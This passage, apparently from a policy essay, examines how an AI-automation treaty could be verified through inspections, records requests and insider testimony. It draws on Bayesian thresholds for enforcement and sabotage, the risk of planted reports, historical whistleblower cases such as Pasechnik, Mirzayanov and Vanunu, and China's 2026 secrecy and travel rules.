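| Challenge inspection | Visits at short notice and examines the systems | Days of disruption, greater risk to secrets and damage to its reputation |
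| Precautionary pause | Demands that some or all of the chips stop while it investigates | Possibly very large financial losses |

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example reports that agents, rather than the two people named in the declaration, have chosen the team's experiments since June. The verifier might first ask the laboratory about five teams, so that the question does not identify the engineer. The laboratory may answer that both people are on leave and have named substitutes. Baker and colleagues note that in arms control, standing commissions of experts have helped settle such misunderstandings before they became disputes.

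If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can ask for the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records would contradict the declaration if the laboratory had crossed the line, and a 10% chance if it had not, perhaps because of careless record-keeping. A contradiction would raise the verifier's belief from 39% to 79%, and records that supported the declaration would lower it to 22%. The verifier can therefore learn nearly as much from one records request as from a second witness, without putting another employee at risk.

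Baker and colleagues call the next stage a focused investigation, in which the verifier applies its usual methods more intensively to the people or sites it has doubts about, for example by interviewing more of a team. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant measure its whole stock of material again. The work is expensive for everyone, which gives laboratories a reason to keep their records in order. If doubts remain, the parties could agree to let more people read the declarations. Baker and colleagues would start with the laboratory's own staff, and let inspectors read its code only if earlier steps did not resolve the doubts.

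A government's refusal of an inspection differs as evidence from a scientist's refusal of an interview, because a frightened scientist in Iraq might have refused a private interview whatever the truth was, while a government can admit inspectors without fearing for its own safety. Baker and colleagues observe that verifiers of nuclear agreements may presume an uncooperative state is breaking the rules. A treaty could also make refusal itself a violation. Presuming guilt would be fair only if the inspectors had offered reasonable protection for trade secrets, since an innocent government might refuse in order to protect them.

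A pause would be justified only in an extreme case, because it would set back an innocent laboratory as much as a guilty one. It would also stop only the declared chips, so a covert project could continue on undeclared ones.

Their most debatable idea is to impose part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, when the evidence is inconclusive. They want to deter a state from committing a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. This is a real danger under a limit on automation, because a laboratory could hand one more decision to its agents each month and have an excuse every time. But if a laboratory received a partial penalty whenever the probability of a violation was 39%, the penalty would fall on an innocent laboratory about three times out of five. Adding up the evidence would be fairer. Ten ambiguous findings with ten different causes are unlikely at an honest laboratory,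 and the verifier could set a penalty for the pattern once it had ruled out a shared cause, such as a badly designed form.

### When the response is sabotage or force

The standard of proof for acting on testimony should rise with the damage that a mistake would do. A laboratory can recover from a mistaken request for records. If a rival state destroys its data centre because of mistaken testimony, the damage cannot be reversed, and the logs that could have proved the laboratory's innocence may be lost too.

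Let H be the harm of attacking an innocent laboratory and M the extra harm of sparing a guilty one. Attacking makes sense only if belief exceeds:

H ÷ (H + M)

If attacking an innocent laboratory is as bad as failing to attack a guilty one, the threshold for attacking is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and even the two independent reports in the example, which raise the probability of guilt to 88%, are not enough. A state that attacked whenever its belief reached 88% would hit an innocent laboratory in about 12 of every 100 attacks. According to Time, the Iraq war killed 4,486 American troops, 318 from allied countries and untold thousands of Iraqis. A strike on a nuclear power's AI project could start a much larger war.

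M also depends on what else the state could do. If inspectors can reach the laboratory within a day, a state loses little by waiting for them, so M is small and the threshold is very high. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage would answer that a fully automated laboratory could gain a decisive lead in the time an investigation takes. If so, M is larger and the threshold is lower. But the same argument can be made about any accusation, true or false, and a state that accepts it each time will end up attacking on one informant's testimony.

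A third country could use false testimony to provoke sabotage. Suppose the United States and China had each promised to sabotage the other's project if it fully automated AI research. A government that wanted one of them weakened could recruit a real engineer at an American laboratory, supply forged logs, and have the engineer approach a Chinese official. It could then arrange for a supposed second witness to tell the same story in another country. Most of the story would be true, including the names, buildings and machines, so checking those details would make the informants look reliable.

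UNSCOM's record of the meeting with Kamel describes a small example of such a forgery. In April 1995 inspectors had received a fax of the first page of a document about the nuclear programme, supposedly sent to Kamel. Kamel said it was full of mistakes and guessed that a foreign intelligence service had produced it. The inspectors had already concluded it was fake. They could show it to its supposed recipient, which a state planning a surprise attack could not do without giving itself away.

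The risk of planted reports greatly weakens testimony. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a hostile government has planted a report, whether or not the laboratory is guilty. A single report then raises the verifier's belief in the laboratory's guilt from 5% to only 11%. If the same government would have planted two matching reports, receiving both raises that belief from 5% to only about 10%, because a careful plotter would make the stories match. More informants of this kind would not help. The verifier would need evidence that the plotter could not stage, such as logs that match the hashes deposited months earlier, or answers from employees whom the inspectors picked at random.

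How states respond to accusations also affects the chance that someone will plant one. A false accusation that can lead only to an inspection gains the plotter little and may expose the plotter's agent, but one that can lead to a missile strike is an easy way to attack an enemy with somebody else's weapons. Governments could reduce the temptation by announcing that they will never attack on testimony alone, however many people agree. Baker and colleagues also suggest that several parties should have to approve enforcement. This would help only if each party examined the original evidence, because governments that had all received the same informant's story would be in the same position as the analysts who counted Curveball among several sources.

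## States that punish people who report

A hostile government can plant a false report, and a government with something to hide can suppress true ones by treating the people who make them as spies. If it succeeds, inspectors receive no reports, just as they would if the laboratory were honest.

In 1993, Rotblat discussed how reporting could work in states that punish people who report, using Iraq under Saddam Hussein as the example. He assumed that most states had already joined a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons and made reporting violations a legal duty. If Iraq refused to join, other states would treat its refusal as a declaration that it wanted nuclear weapons, and would respond with sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to let the treaty's monitors open offices in the country, where its citizens could report. Rotblat thought a few genuine reports would be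 enough to start an investigation and stop the violation.

A state's refusal to accept a reporting clause might reveal less than he hoped. The states that negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did not agree to one, and none of them had nuclear weapons to hide. China and the United States would each have ordinary reasons to refuse such a clause for AI, since it would weaken their control over other secrets too. They also have less to fear from import controls as a penalty, which might have stopped Iraq but which other states could not easily impose on the two countries that lead the industry.

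Pressuring states to join might also bring in members that never meant to comply. Portnoy cites a study of arms agreements from 1919 to 1939, which found that states often violated treaties imposed on them, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and mostly kept those they had freely negotiated. A government that joined only to escape sanctions might pass the law that Rotblat wanted and let its police ignore it.

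One historical case partly tests his claim that a few reports would be enough. The Soviet Union broke a treaty on biological weapons for nearly two decades before two of its senior scientists left and described what it was doing. The treaty had no reporting clause, so the case cannot show how well one would work, but it shows what a secretive state did after insiders exposed it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

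The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and, around the same time, began a new programme that used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. The decision to start the programme was secret and the records are still classified, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which was founded in 1973 and posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

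The programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Spectator (1993) reported that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees and an annual budget of 100 million roubles in the 1980s.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, next to a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Christopher Davis, who later inspected Soviet laboratories for Britain, told PBS that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed there was a large secret programme, but that academics had cast doubt on the earlier evidence.

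In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while visiting France. The programme he described was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, fled to the United States with his family. In *Biohazard*, which he wrote as Ken Alibek, he says he gave American officials "their first comprehensive picture" of the programme.

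These two were much better witnesses than Curveball. Western officials could question them directly, and both witnesses had seen the programme from different levels. Pasechnik knew several institutes in detail, while Alibek had a better view of Biopreparat as a whole. Inspectors who later visited the sites Pasechnik had described found his account accurate.

The most worrying fact for a verifier is that 16 years passed between Biopreparat's founding and the first known report of the programme, which came when Pasechnik defected. If all 25,000 employees could have reported it during that time, they produced one known report in 400,000 person-years, or about 0.00025% per person per year, which is below even the lowest rate that Grimes calculated. However, many employees probably did not know what the work was for. FAS puts the number of experts on deadly pathogens at 1,000 to 2,000, and counting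 only 2,000 people gives a rate of about 0.003%. At that rate, five people running a fully automated laboratory would produce a report about once every 6,000 years.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on one event, and intelligence services may have had sources who were never named. Nobody had offered Soviet scientists a safe way to report, either. But the true rate would have to be more than 100 times the estimate to reach the illustrative 0.5% for staff without a protected channel.

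### What the reports achieved

Documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that after Pasechnik defected, Soviet leaders knew he could expose them and decided to go on hiding their biological weapons programme. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation, and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet denial. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day, and two Communist Party officials complained that the diplomat who had circulated it had "no right to disclose" anything about biological weapons.

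On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the military industries, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a very selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other and to Gorbachev. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

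The first Western visits took place in January 1991, 15 months after Pasechnik defected. The two sides spent much of that time negotiating the rules, and the delay let the institutes clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials closed off laboratories by claiming that visitors would need to be quarantined. At another, technical staff admitted they were studying smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side during these visits, later confirmed the deception.

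President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to further visits. That November, Russia held an official inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, but the American and British observers had to ask the questions while the Russian members watched. Western teams made four more visits in 1993 and 1994, including one to an institute they had seen in 1991. They never got into the military laboratories, and by 1996 the process had ended. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Russia's later position that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

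Rotblat was therefore right that a few reports can start an investigation, but this one did not force the state to tell the full truth. It was also so slow that a laboratory planning to hand its research to AI within a year could have finished before the first inspector arrived.

Compartmentalisation also kept the programme hidden after the Soviet Union collapsed. Zilinskas writes that nearly everything known about it comes from the civilian side. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn how the leadership made its main decisions, though they picked up some facts from military scientists in relaxed moments. The officers who ran the military side have said nothing except to deny it. A defector from an AI company might similarly describe the company's experiments in detail but know nothing about a military project that used its models.

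### Speaking out at home

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons, where his job was to keep foreign intelligence services from detecting its work. In September 1992, just after negotiators had completed the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the newspaper Moscow News that Russia had secretly developed a new and more powerful type of nerve agent, now known as Novichok. Mirzayanov was still living in Russia when the article appeared.

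The security service arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets. A closed trial began in January 1994, but prosecutors dropped the case in March after protests by foreign scientists and politicians. He later moved to the United States. In 2018, an attack in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok agent, and Britain blamed Russia. Members of the Convention added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals the next year, 27 years after Mirzayanov, a well-placed insider, had accurately reported on them in public.

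Governments can also punish insiders without a trial. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) describes Petrenko, who linked his illnesses to the top-secret chemical weapons laboratory at Shikhany. He says the military persecuted him for years, even while he discussed the matter only with doctors, friends and colleagues. His service record shows that the army sent him to clean up radiation at Chernobyl for 50 days, although physicians had found him unfit. Russia had no need to charge him with anything, so a treaty that banned only prosecution would not have helped him.

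Democracies punish such disclosures too. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985, photographed its interior. In 1986 he gave the pictures to The Sunday Times in London, and experts who studied them estimated that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 warheads. Before the newspaper published the story, an Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, more than 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission.

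Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu did not expose a violation of it, and a clause like Rotblat's would not have covered him. A laboratory employee in a country that stayed outside an AI treaty would be in the same position. Portnoy noted in 1971 that both the United States and the Soviet Union had severe penalties for revealing national security information, and that social ostracism could deter people even if governments repealed those penalties.

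### China's AI companies in 2026

A Chinese researcher who reported to foreign inspectors today would risk criminal punishment. China's criminal law punishes anyone who illegally gives state secrets or intelligence to foreign organisations, with sentences of up to life imprisonment, or death in the gravest cases. In 2023 the government widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents, data or materials related to national security and interests, so a researcher could be punished for sharing a file that is not an official secret. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, still requires people in secret posts to get permission to travel abroad, and they remain under restrictions for a time after they leave the job.

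These laws leave AI researchers unsure of what they may say. An official could later decide that even non-military information, such as whether AI agents choose a company's experiments, relates to national interests. Researchers therefore have little reason to risk reporting it.

The government has also made it harder for some researchers to leave the country. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 28 September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need official approval for even short trips abroad. Some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed approval themselves. The rule is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to the families of everyone on the list. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that officials plan to add more people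 over time.

China had long imposed such travel limits on nuclear scientists, key university researchers and executives of state companies, and in some cases on their families, according to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. Private AI companies now fall under similar rules. Border regulations that took effect on 15 September also let the authorities stop citizens from leaving for breaking technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the country's internet regulator has promised that ordinary travellers need not worry.

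The government says it is worried about losing technology to the United States, and it has not mentioned arms control. But the limits would also block the routes that the Soviet defectors took. Pasechnik defected during a trip abroad, and Alibek took his family with him. A researcher whose spouse and children must stay home whenever he or she travels is much less likely to do either.

The travel list could also help a verifier a little, because it names the people a government considers important. The public would see its effect when a well-known researcher stopped attending conferences, and inspectors would then know whom to ask for.

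The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch in any organisation with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate the branch's activities. In 2015 the police announced plans to open security offices at large internet companies. Many party branches do little more than hold meetings, so their existence does not prove that anyone is watching the researchers. But neither a Chinese engineer nor the inspectors would know which employees report to officials.

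Some insiders speak anyway. In July 2025 someone claiming to work for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, posted an anonymous account of its Pangu language models on GitHub, a code-sharing site (AI Whistleblower Initiative, *INSIDE AI #16*, 2025). The author alleged that one team, the Small Model Lab, had repeatedly taken trained models from Alibaba and DeepSeek and presented them as Huawei's own work. According to the post, the lab trained one of these models on bad data to remove signs of its origin, while another team struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own chips.

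The account fits an earlier analysis by a group called HonestAGI, which found a correlation of 0.927 between the parameters of one Pangu model and an Alibaba model. Correlations between similar models are usually no higher than 0.7. Huawei denied building on another company's model and said that using open-source code was common practice. Nobody has publicly identified the account's author, but the internal details that make the story believable would also help Huawei find that person.

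The allegations concern copying between Chinese companies, a subject that may have felt safer to discuss than a state project. They would still interest a verifier comparing Huawei's staff with its output. A team that copied a rival's model would look unusually productive for its size, and the anonymous author's account could explain the high output without AI having done the research. Rotblat proposed that an inspectorate ignore anonymous reports, and one that did so would have missed this explanation.

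### Equal rules, unequal information

The same newsletter also describes two accounts from American companies, both written under the authors' real names. Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI, published a mostly favourable description of how the company works. It said that about eight engineers, four researchers and five other people had taken the coding product Codex from its first lines of code to public launch in seven weeks. A Chinese analyst could use such figures to compare staff with output, without needing an inspector. At Meta, the researcher Tijmen Blankevoort criticised the AI division in an essay that reached the press, and said that more than 100 colleagues had written in support.

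Identical treaty rights to interview staff and receive reports in both countries would therefore produce more information about the United States. In the table's example, 30 people know of a violation, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year in an open state, against 0.05% in a closed one. Nobody makes a false report, and the verifier initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the laboratory is breaking the treaty.

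| | Open state | Closed state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a report within a year if there is a violation | 79% | 1.5% |
| Verifier's belief in a violation after a year without reports | 1.1% | 4.9% |

An open state can largely show that it is complying by letting its people speak. In a closed state, where people who report are punished, a verifier can learn almost nothing from a year without reports. A closed state that is keeping its promises therefore cannot use its researchers' silence to prove this to a rival that is considering sabotage. The open state also loses, because it has revealed a good deal and learned little in return, and its legislature may refuse to ratify the treaty for that reason.

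Portnoy's 1971 proposal for a ban on missiles with several warheads dealt with this imbalance by relying on different evidence for each side. Instruments would detect Soviet missile tests, which the Soviets still needed to run before they could trust the weapon. The United States had already run such tests, so evidence of its compliance would come mainly from budgets, contracts, debates in Congress and the press. Reports from citizens would supplement both. An AI treaty could similarly give each side the same number of inspection days but let it choose how to divide them between interviews and checks on computers. The United States would probably use more of its days to check computers in China.

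Demands for reciprocal inspections can also obstruct an investigation. After Western governments accused the Soviet Union, it asked to inspect American sites in return. Its inspectors found derelict weapons plants and claimed that the United States had kept them in reserve. When Russians later asked to visit two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene personally to get them in. The drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies, which already hide their best methods from each other, might react similarly.

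The gap between China and the United States may be narrower than it seems, and China is ahead in disclosing who works on AI models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI list the people who worked on their models, while Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough for outsiders to count the people who worked on theirs. American companies also keep much of their work private. French-Owen thought OpenAI published too little of its safety research, and the company has since dismissed three safety researchers over contacts with an outside organisation.

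The American government could make its laboratories much more secretive by treating their work as a matter of national security. Since 1951 it has been able to order private inventors to keep their patent applications secret, and several thousand such orders are in force. If it took control of a leading laboratory, the staff would probably need security clearances, with obligations that continued after they left. Mulligan, who left the CIA in 2014, still submitted his article on AI and espionage to the agency for review before publishing it in 2026. Under such rules, French-Owen could not have posted his account without a similar review. If two governments both treated their laboratories this way, they would learn very little from each other's staff.

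### Bringing witnesses and inspectors together

The 2025 draft treaty would guarantee asylum, but asylum works best for people already abroad. Someone inside China would have to reach an embassy or an inspectors' office and then negotiate a way out. In 2012 Chen Guangcheng, a Chinese lawyer who had escaped from house arrest, took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing. After talks between the two governments, he flew to New York with his wife and children. A Chinese court later jailed his nephew, who had fought with officials when they broke into his home to look for Chen. Asylum for the immediate family alone would not remove the threat to other relatives.

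Interviews abroad raise the same difficulty earlier, because the state must let the witness leave. A treaty could forbid travel bans on anyone inspectors ask to see, and count a late or refused exit permit as a violation. It should cover the family's permits too. Even then, the government could still reach some relatives, as the former inspector warned about Iraq. Researchers might therefore answer more frankly if interviewed in the inspectors' own building in the researchers' country, since they could be back at work within the hour and nobody would need a permit.

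Mulligan's account of surveillance explains why routine visits to inspectors would suit a closed state especially well. Security services can combine cameras, facial recognition and AI to find unusual movements, but they struggle when the suspicious act looks like something everyone does. His example is a spy who leaves a message in a discarded paper cup in a city where scores of people drop litter. If every researcher visits the inspectors twice a year, camera footage of the visits doesn't help identify who reported something.

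Portnoy, following an idea of Seymour Melman's, suggested that inspectors post letters to themselves from various parts of the country and treat any that disappeared as evidence of interference. Inspectors could test emails and phone calls the same way. This would show whether messages arrive, but not whether anyone monitors them.

Another option is to send scientists instead of inspectors. In a 1992 agreement, Russia, Britain and the United States envisaged long-term exchanges of scientists between their biological facilities, but they argued about visits and never arranged the exchanges. Exchanges through the International Science and Technology Center did take place, and built some confidence about the direction of Russian research, but they rarely revealed anything about the old programme. A foreign researcher who spent a year in an AI laboratory would probably notice whether people still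 chose the experiments there. Companies would be reluctant to admit one, because anyone who understood the experiments well enough to judge this could also take the ideas home. They might accept exchanges on shared safety problems, where a visitor would learn less about the rest of the laboratory.

Where no witness can reach the inspectors, states will use their own intelligence services. Inspectors may dislike depending on these services, but without Pasechnik's and Alibek's information the Western teams would not have known which Soviet buildings to ask about or which explanations to doubt. Mulligan argues that human spies will become more valuable as AI floods electronic communications with forgeries, and he wants American officers to learn more about AI so that they can recruit sources in the field. He concedes that spies become less valuable as fewer people have access to the secrets,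 which happens as a laboratory automates its research.

Automation also makes it easier for a government to choose loyal staff. Portnoy quotes a 1963 article by Bowen, who thought that any large secret research effort would contain weak links, because the most patriotic and fearful scientists are not usually the most creative. A government that relied on human talent had to employ some independent-minded people who might talk. If AI systems supply the ideas, it can choose its few remaining staff for loyalty alone.

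### Inspectors or recruiters

The same features that protect a whistleblower would help a foreign spy. At a laboratory of 1,000 people, the routine described earlier would produce 2,000 conversations a year between researchers and foreign officials that the laboratory could not overhear. These would give an intelligence service a very good way to meet potential agents. Fear of spying helped defeat citizen reporting even in the United States during the Cold War, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*.

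Mulligan's article gives a suspicious government further reason to object. He observes that many people who work on AI have doubts about it, and that some care more about the danger to humanity than about which country wins. He suggests that intelligence officers tell them that only the United States can develop AI with care. People with such doubts are also the most likely to report a violation to an inspectorate. A Chinese official could reasonably ask how the inspectors would know whether an American colleague was recruiting a researcher for intelligence or asking about violations, and an American official could ask the same about a Chinese colleague.

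A treaty could pair inspectors of different nationalities, so that each would see if the other tried to recruit someone as a spy. But this may discourage witnesses from speaking openly. A Chinese researcher interviewed by an American inspector and one from a country friendly to China would have to assume that the Chinese government might hear everything. If both inspectors came from rivals that distrust China, the researcher might speak freely, but the Chinese government would have good reason to object. Inspectors from countries that depend on neither power might satisfy both sides, though few such countries have many AI experts to spare.

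The yes-or-no form described earlier would be little use to a recruiter, especially if researchers sealed their answers and inspectors from several countries opened a whole month's forms together. The inspectors could then speak privately only with people who answered "yes" and a random sample of others, which would reduce the number of meetings without exposing anyone.

States could also promise never to recruit anyone who has used the channel, but nobody could check whether they kept it. An intelligence service that broke the promise would risk destroying the channel, because one exposed spy would let the other government treat every visitor as a suspect. That risk might restrain a service that wanted the inspections to last, but it would do little once a researcher offered to hand over the design of the laboratory's best model.
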